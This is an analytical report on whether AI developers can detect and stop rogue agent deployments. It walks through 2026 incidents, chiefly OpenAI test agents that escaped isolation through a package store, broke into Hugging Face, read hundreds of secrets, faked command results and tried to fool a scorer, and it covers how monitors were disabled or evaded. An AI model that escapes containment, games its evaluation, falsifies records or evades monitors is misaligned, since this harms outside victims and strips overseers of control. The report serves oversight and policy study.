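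METR asked whether the companies' own agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how hard it would be to remove one. It drew on its own tests, the companies' accounts of their monitoring, a collection of 44 incidents, and the three weeks that its researcher had spent attacking Anthropic's monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the evidence:

- **Means:** agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check.
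- **Motive:** agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.
- **Opportunity:** monitoring caught many cases of harmful behavior, but its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The evidence on motive is the weakest part of its case. An agent that cheats on a test has shown that it will break rules to finish a task, and METR had to judge whether such an agent might also run agents without permission.

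METR also concluded that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or make one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. Agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at programming. They also had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor could usually read their plans. The METR researcher who disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort was a human playing the part of an AI, and the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes.

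This finding is a fair reason for optimism, but it applies only once a company has begun to respond. METR's evidence suggests that a serious response would almost always have worked against the models of early 2026, but METR did not estimate how often a company would launch one. If companies responded to seven in ten rogue deployments, the other three would continue, even if they would have been easy to shut down.

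Harms that need scale, such as large amounts of unauthorized research, are less of a worry. A small rogue deployment can do little of this harm, and a growing one becomes easier to notice because it uses chips that somebody else wants. This is less reassuring about stolen credentials and altered software, which need only a few agents and still work after those agents stop.

The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently, and each could redact its own information. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, partly to protect its working relationships. These terms are more likely to have removed bad news than good, so the warning about small rogue deployments is probably not exaggerated, while the reassuring finding deserves a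 little more caution.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By early November it seems not to have published one, but it had published narrower work on single companies, including the summer pilot at OpenAI and the November review of Anthropic's research automation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. The finding that a rogue deployment would not survive a serious response therefore predates both Claude Mythos 5 and Astra.

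### How long discovery took in 2026

Since so much depends on when a response begins, the delays in actual incidents are informative.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model learns to game its rewards during training | February | Within about three days | Anthropic |
| Claude models break into three organizations during outside tests | From April | July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
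| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | By 26 May | Apparently months before September | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act against real targets in a British government test | 25–28 July | By 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| An OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | About 15 minutes after its first successful query, when a staff member acknowledged the alert | An automatic alert at OpenAI |

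Anthropic acted quickly in February because it was watching a training run in progress. Staff saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and went back to a version from three days earlier. In the three breaches, Anthropic relied on an outside company's test environment to keep its models off the internet. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test records afterwards. The delay in noticing the breaches affected systems outside the company. Anadolu Agency reports that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 of them.

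The British case was noticed sooner because the tester was looking for problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one challenge 122 times after deliberately giving the models internet access. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets, and one tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute made this public on 4 August, a week after the last run. Anthropic still had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its report in mid-August.

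The wiki case is the least certain. Moody (2026) writes in an opinion column, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, that OpenAI agents used the site as a message board while solving tasks, and that some made edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public. If so, the company had noticed but was slow to tell outsiders.

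The table can include only incidents that someone eventually found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. Outsiders noticed two of the six incidents first, because the agents were attacking an outsider's systems or taking an outsider's test. Outsiders have no such chance when a model misbehaves only inside its developer's network, so the developer depends on its own monitors or on visible damage, such as the missing jobs at Anthropic.

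Once a company knows of a problem, it can act quickly. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but they had already had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

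## OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in: from first warning to full stop

A team inside OpenAI noticed part of the problem, forbidden internet access, around 26 May 2026, weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began ending runs on 19 July, about 54 days after the team noticed. Its technical report gives dates for most of the warnings and decisions in between, which makes it possible to check premises 3 to 6 of the off-switch argument one at a time: whether OpenAI could stop the agents, whether someone with authority knew enough, whether that person ordered a stop, and whether the stop came soon enough.

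The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could reach Artifactory, the internal package store, to install software, and they used it as a message board.

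Two other accounts help to check OpenAI's. Hugging Face published one on 29 July, which *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes as more technical than OpenAI's. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist, who spent six days at OpenAI on a project separate from the summer's monitoring pilot. It estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

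| Date (UTC) | Event | Distance from the first stop |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | 54 days before |
| 27 June | On-call staff advise that a run need not stop | 22 days before |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents control Artifactory, and take it offline | 14 days before |
| 7 July | Testing resumes | 12 days before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 8 days before |
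| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off | 6 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 days before |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert reaches OpenAI | 5 hours 34 minutes before |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts ending ExploitGym runs | – |
| 23 July | Teams report the model family shut down | 4 days after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model | 6 days after |
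| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint | 10 days after |

### 26 May: a team sees the message board

Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since 12 May, when one asked for a file that it needed for its task but could not reach. By 26 May some had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, OpenAI writes, "an internal team" saw an agent using this message board and instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom, if anyone, the team told.

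Whoever owned the training run could presumably have ended it, and whoever ran Artifactory could have closed Artifactory's route to the internet. Ending the run would have set back research models that OpenAI did not plan to sell. Closing the route would probably have been less disruptive, though tasks that needed new software might have failed. Neither step would have looked urgent, because an agent searching for a missing file had not obviously hurt anyone.

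In hindsight, this was probably the most useful time to act, because the models were still learning. OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model and found that agents probed the systems around them more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. A stop in May would have removed some of the models' opportunity to learn this behavior, but it might not have removed all of it, because OpenAI also found rare cases of improvised communication in the training of other models.

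On the same day, agents in an unrelated job wrote files to Hugging Face using access tokens that its users had left exposed. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July break-in, and does not say whether the team that saw the message board knew about the file writes.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the run continue

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a security tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI's on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required".

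This is the clearest stop decision in OpenAI's account. The people who made it had confirmed that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving around the network. They seem to have missed the administrator access, which OpenAI describes finding only on 5 July. The on-call staff could at least have recommended a stop, although OpenAI does not say who would have had to order it.

Stopping would have lost OpenAI only one run of a test, which it could have repeated after closing the gap. No release depended on the research model. Continuing did more damage, even counting only OpenAI's own losses. Agents kept control of Artifactory for another week, and late on 4 July their traffic brought it down for everyone who used it.

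OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so once responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym, it may have looked like expected behavior. Letting the alert go would also be easier to understand if on-call staff saw hundreds of similar alerts in an ordinary month that led nowhere, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

### 5 to 7 July: testing resumes

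On 5 July, while restoring Artifactory, responders found that the agents had created an account and could run commands on the system. They took Artifactory offline, saved its storage and canceled the agents' credentials. They fixed the known weaknesses, told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had used, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI paused several evaluations during this work and approved the restart on 7 July.

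The stop was already in force during those two days, so nobody had to argue for it, and withholding approval meant only a further delay to some hacking tests. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents lacked the most important information. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. The saved storage presumably contained many of the messages too.

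Better sensors would not fix this failure of premise 4. Several employees had seen the board, but the company's leaders still did not know what it meant. OpenAI says that new kinds of agent behavior do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognizing them can take several specialist teams. The security staff found the flaw and fixed it, as they would have after an ordinary break-in. Someone who studied model behavior might have asked why separate agents were cooperating to exploit it, and whether they would look for another flaw.

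The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 on 7 July, and at 00:06 the next morning agents were back on the internet by another route.

### 8 to 13 July: nobody at OpenAI knows

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. About 1,200 of them found the new message boards and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says the agents went from their first command on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

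Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the strings.

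OpenAI could not have made any decision about the break-in that week because, as far as its account shows, nobody there knew about it. The company already used monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not turned them on for these evaluations. It had also left out the safeguards used in customers' sessions, because it was trying to measure raw hacking ability. OpenAI later found that the prompt and harness it uses in ChatGPT could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Stix and colleagues had warned in 2025 that companies might apply weaker safeguards to internal models than to products, and here the difference was very large.

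The agents did not raise the alarm either. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few agents refused to take part, and many noted that the attack was outside the scope of the test before carrying on. A company cannot count on a cautious minority of agents to report the rest, at least without training them to do so and giving them somewhere to report.

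Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know why. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack, so this was probably not a decision to stop it. It still had a similar effect, as activity on the board fell steeply, though this was also partly because the attack had turned up little that helped with the scorer.

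The remaining agents kept going and downloaded Hugging Face's private code early on 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out later that day, and some agents noted on the board or in their reasoning that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

### 16 to 19 July: OpenAI asks about its own data

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data.

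OpenAI was then running a large hacking test whose agents had compromised one of its own systems less than two weeks earlier. Anyone who knew this and had seen Hugging Face's disclosure might have paused the test for a day or two to rule it out as the source. A pause would have been about as disruptive as in June. Understandably, nobody did this, since the people who dealt with Hugging Face may not have been the people who dealt with Artifactory, and the disclosure did not mention OpenAI. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI does not say whether they had already found it by the 17th.

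Meanwhile, agents still running at OpenAI had turned to its internal systems. At 12:03 on 19 July, just after five on a Sunday morning in California, a security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests involving Artifactory roles (sets of permissions). Responders connected the alert to ExploitGym and began ending the runs at 17:37.

Much of the worst damage inside OpenAI happened in those five and a half hours. By 14:43 agents had read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines that ran Artifactory, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards had applied to this alert, the runs would have ended by about 12:33, before any of this happened. OpenAI does not describe the agents using the security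 tool's credentials, but an agent that did so might have been able to avoid setting off the next alert.

In OpenAI's favor, its staff ordered this stop before they knew the agents had attacked anyone else. They made the connection only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI then told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, made its own role public.

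### Ten days to finish stopping

OpenAI continued to use the model after the test ended. It knew on 20 July that its agents had broken into another company, yet the model that drove the attack stayed in use in at least some places for days. Teams reported that all work with the model family was shut down by 23 July, and OpenAI locked down the weights. However, OpenAI also says that all training and use of the main model, and of models derived from it, ended on 25 July, and it does not explain the difference. The first count may have missed some work, or the earlier report may have covered a narrower set of jobs. The checkpoint found on 29 July shows that the count was still incomplete then.

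On any reading, the main model remained at least partly available for six days after the first stop, and a related model for ten. The delay probably did little harm, because staff had already ended the hacking tests and cut most of the research machines off from the outside world. It would matter more if the model were dangerous in ordinary use, because even a tool as fast as Control Room ends only the jobs that staff know to stop.

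### Did the weights leave?

If the weights had left OpenAI, these stops would have mattered little, since somebody else could have run a copy. Neither the technical report nor OpenAI's shorter post of the same day mentions any sign that the weights left, and neither states that investigators ruled it out. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps could be a response to theft, but they would also be a sensible precaution after agents had read hundreds of the company's secrets.

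The rest of the evidence suggests that the weights stayed at OpenAI. The code that agents left on Hugging Face's servers consisted of small programs that waited for orders from models running at OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, the agents sent out credentials, attack code, stored responses and similar material. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives, at 731 megabytes, traveled into the company rather than out, and a frontier model's weights take up far more space than that. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the recorded reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found that 97 were looking for access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The other categories included gaining shared credentials and helping fellow agents, but none covered escape or self-copying.

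This evidence has two gaps. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the extent of the compromise, and the period they studied ended on 13 July, before agents took over OpenAI's cluster. OpenAI listed alarms for unusual volumes of data among the controls it was adding after the incident, so it may not have had them across its research network in July. There is no public evidence of stolen weights, but the public has only OpenAI's account of most of what happened after 13 July.

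### Two readings of the same 54 days

Critics can say that OpenAI had an off switch all along and declined to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the means its staff used on 19 July were unavailable on 27 June. OpenAI partly accepts the criticism. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its post of the same day that they "should have".

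The word "declined" fits 27 June, when people who had confirmed a real breach of isolation advised against a stop. It fits the other dates less well. OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw the board in May had any say over the run. The restart on 7 July was a bad decision made without a fact that other employees had, and from 8 to 13 July there was nobody to decline a stop. Only 27 June is a good example for the argument that developers will not stop their own models, because the other failures were about who knew what.

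An optimist can correctly answer that the agents were on OpenAI's computers the whole time and that the stop worked once somebody ordered it. This supports premise 3. OpenAI does not report that any agent resisted the shutdown, and the attack shrank when runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

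The stop ended the agents' activity inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face had already ended the break-in on its own systems six days earlier by locking the agents out. OpenAI's off switch made no difference to the outside victim whose systems the agents penetrated most deeply, so premise 6 failed even though premise 3 held.

The agents' aims also made them easy to stop. They wanted to pass a test, and some crashed or gave up their own runs to gather information for the others. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. Agents that behave this way are unlikely to resist a shutdown. But they had administrator access to parts of OpenAI's systems for much of the time between 26 June and 19 July, and a model that wanted to avoid a shutdown could have used that time to prepare. The case is therefore good evidence only that a developer can stop agents that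 don't mind being stopped.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. If so, the company has since filled the gap in monitoring that left it blind for a week.

The dates make the claim plausible. Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then agents had been getting onto the internet for more than two days, and the main message board was over 29 hours old. Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs, found that 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages in the board's first three hours. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would also have had a lot to notice. One agent wrote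 "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board, and many stated outright that they were cheating. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, but a search for agents trying to disguise their reasoning found none.

OpenAI's evidence is weaker than its wording suggests, however. It tested its monitors on the incident after the fact, but does not say whether these were the versions it had improved, using what it learned in the investigation, to spot this type of behavior. A monitor tuned to one incident will do well on that incident, but the next one may look different. OpenAI also does not say how many false pages the system would have sent while watching tens of thousands of agents whose assigned task was hacking. If there were many, a true page might have received the same response as the one in June.

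Wijk and colleagues could not settle this. OpenAI set the dates for their investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from before the store's rebuild. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. Their review therefore did not assess the sighting in May, the advice on 27 June, the restart or the response on 19 July, when people at OpenAI made the decisions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they wrote, although they state that the text notes any removal important to their conclusions. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation, but its report does not say which findings.

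Their work gives some reason for caution about using AI systems to read other AI systems' records. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. An early search for deception missed the agents' attempts to fake the recorded results of their own commands. A later search, designed to find such attempts, found at least 96 transcripts with faked results, about 7 percent of the total, and still missed some. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. But OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless its monitors read a different record. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning would be less vulnerable to faked results, as long as agents don't tamper with their reasoning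 too.

If the claim is nevertheless true and a page had gone out on 9 July, responders as slow as those of 19 July would still have ended the runs in time, with most of a day to spare. But they would first have had to decide to end them, and on 27 June the on-call staff did not recommend ending a run even though they had an alert and a correct explanation of it. The 30-minute rule makes a different decision more likely, because nobody could have shown that the June alert was false.

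## Why a developer that has noticed may not stop

OpenAI's on-call staff may have underrated the danger in June. But a company can also judge a danger correctly and still have its own reasons to continue. That would be a bigger problem for the off-switch argument, because better monitoring would not help.

### The stopping threshold

Whoever decides whether to stop weighs the cost of stopping, C, against the loss that stopping would avoid if the warning is real, L. If p is the chance that the warning is real, stopping is worthwhile when p × L > C, or equivalently when p is above the stopping threshold, C / L.

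The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that a real problem would cost the company $100 million and society as a whole $10 billion, and that the cost of a pause is proportional to its length. Flagship training is the run that will produce the company's next main model.

| What stops | Cost (C) | Company's threshold | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, for an hour | $8,300 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
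| One test, for a day | $0.2 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Flagship training, for an hour | $0.9 million | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Flagship training, for two weeks | $300 million | 300% | 3% |

This company would never halt flagship training for two weeks, even if it knew that the warning was real, because the probability would have to reach 300 percent. Society would want the halt at any probability above 3 percent, so above that level the company's best choice for itself is the wrong one for everyone else.

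False alarms can make even a cheap pause not worth its cost. Suppose that one alert in 1,000 is real, so p is 0.1 percent. This is below the 0.2 percent threshold for pausing a single test for a day, so the developer keeps the test running. Pausing for a day after each of 1,000 alerts would cost $200 million and prevent one loss of $100 million, so even conscientious staff may let the test continue after such alerts.

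If each pause lasts only an hour, pausing a cheap test becomes worthwhile. A thousand such pauses would cost about $8.3 million, which is worth spending to prevent a $100 million loss, provided that an hour is long enough for staff to find out whether the alert is real. These figures favor pausing first and investigating afterwards, which is roughly what happens when a monitor stops a job by itself through Control Room. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts investigation first. For flagship training, even a one-hour pause is too expensive at p = 0.1 percent, at least if the company counts only its own losses.

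Better filtering of alerts helps as much as cheaper pauses. If staff receive one real warning for every 50 false ones, p is about 2 percent. That is ten times the threshold for pausing the test for a day and more than twice the threshold for pausing flagship training for an hour, but still well below the threshold for a two-week pause.

### Who pays for stopping, and who pays for carrying on

The cost of a stop depends mostly on what the AI is doing. Stopping a research model that nobody plans to sell loses no revenue. Stopping a model that customers pay for loses revenue at once, and halting flagship training delays revenue from the next model. Investors may react to either the loss or the delay. Anthropic recently went public, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, so its shareholders can now respond to news of a delay within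 minutes. A listing may also encourage a developer to stop, since shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk from them.

A developer's dependence on its own models probably matters more in the long run. When a model only helps with emails, staff can do without it for a week. If it leads a quarter of the company's research, as Anthropic says Claude did by September, stopping it removes a quarter of the research effort, including some of the safety work, and perhaps the monitors that watch other models. As companies automate, stopping a model therefore becomes more disruptive, but the harm the model could do also grows. A company's threshold for stopping falls only if its own share of that harm grows faster than its dependence.

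The company may bear only a small share of the harm. Hugging Face had to clean up after OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI bears that cost only to the extent that it faces lawsuits, lost customers, regulation or embarrassment. Legal liability, which David Sacks relied on, is the most direct way to make a company take other people's losses into account, but it works only up to what the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for have too little reason to take care. Even an AI company rich enough to compensate a hacked customer could not pay for a global catastrophe.

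Reputation may influence developers where the courts do not, because hiring gives a company a reason to care about safety before anyone has been hurt, and liability does not. In a November essay quoted at length in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually take an interest in the practice. He also claims that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Thezvi accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and suspects that some recruits praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Neither gives figures for any of this.

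The on-call engineer also does not bear the company's C or L. An engineer who halts flagship training over a false alarm will personally have to explain the lost days to annoyed colleagues. If the engineer misses a real problem, the blame will be spread over many people and may never come. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly corrects this, because anyone who pauses under it is only following instructions.

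### Does the developer fear its own model?

An optimist will object that $100 million is far too low a value for L in the cases people worry about most. A developer that lost control of its own model would be the first victim, with its secrets, computers and future at stake, and its executives would face the same dangers as everyone else. If L is $300 billion, the company's threshold for pausing flagship training for two weeks drops from 300 percent to 0.1 percent.

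The objection that developers protect themselves is serious, and some of the evidence from July supports it. OpenAI ended its runs on 19 July to protect its own systems, before it knew of any harm to Hugging Face.

The objection is weaker for ordinary warnings, which rarely look like the beginning of a takeover. An agent that finds an unexpected route to the internet suggests a small loss to somebody and a tiny chance of an enormous one, and people disagree about how likely the enormous loss is. People with higher estimates are also less likely to work at an AI company, so those who make these decisions probably lean toward low estimates.

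L covers only the loss that a stop would avoid. If a rival will soon run a similar model with the same flaws, a developer that stops may lose its lead and still face nearly the same danger. Even a company that greatly fears losing control of AI could therefore conclude that its own pause would achieve little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, which implies that willingness may not be enough.

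### The race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much danger rivals would accept if all of them feared a disaster. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins.

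The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team trim its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

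- Its chance of winning rises by ε / μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the AI succeeds with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore ε × s × e / μ.
- If it wins, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. That costs ε / n, because lower safety matters only when the team wins.

Teams keep reducing safety until the gain from reducing it further equals the loss, which gives a safety level of s = μ / (e × n). If μ is at least e × n, they choose complete safety.

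Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. Setting μ at 1, which means that the ablest team with full precautions would only tie with the weakest team with none, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

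| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always raises the danger, and so does knowing something about capability rather than nothing. More rivals usually raise it too, but can lower it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. AI companies in 2026 see one another's products and test scores, so their situation is closer to the right-hand column than the left. The percentages mean little because nobody knows how to measure μ or e for a real company.

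This result weakens the optimist's objection. Every team in the model ranks disaster as the worst outcome, yet two bitter rivals still face at least an even chance of it. Fear of disaster is not enough to prevent it if each team's precautions mainly benefit whoever is willing to take fewer.

The model leaves out much that could help a developer stop. Each team chooses its safety level once, and a single winner then determines the outcome, so no team can stop midway after seeing a warning or respond to what a rival does. Real developers can do both, and most real warnings concern something smaller than the end of the race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and making agreements that let teams move away from the dangerous equilibrium.

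*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes one such agreement. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. This would lower C, because the company that stops would no longer give up its lead, and raise L, because the pause would also prevent the same danger from appearing at other developers. But the other developers would then lose more when a company reports a failure, and they might suspect the company of reporting it for its own advantage.

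### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can try to bind itself by promising to stop under stated conditions, before it knows how much it would lose by stopping. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

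Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of anyone else from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves many of its stricter future safeguards into the recommendations. The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company noted that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

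This is the race argument adopted as company policy. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Even after testing, it had often been unsure whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Government action had been slow. Some of the safeguards it might need for later models were probably beyond any single company. RAND has described its strictest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

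Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Any strict promise to stop has this weakness, because making the stop automatic puts all the pressure on staff when they decide whether what they have seen crosses the threshold.

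Version 3.0 does keep some commitments to delay. They apply to a "highly capable" model, by which Anthropic means one that could squeeze two years of AI progress at the pace of 2018 to 2024 into one year:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
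- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against careless rivals, which *Racing to the Precipice* identifies as the most dangerous case. Anthropic would presumably reply that a lone pause does the least good in such a race. The commitments also depend on what a model can do and how well the company can argue that the model is safe. They do not require a halt just because staff have caught a model misbehaving.

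The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable itself. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They argued that an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and that a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk but justified release would not have the same effect.

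Williams and Freund became more positive on a closer reading, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also welcomed the new policy's regular risk reports, which cover internal models too. But Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the added openness. They wrote that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

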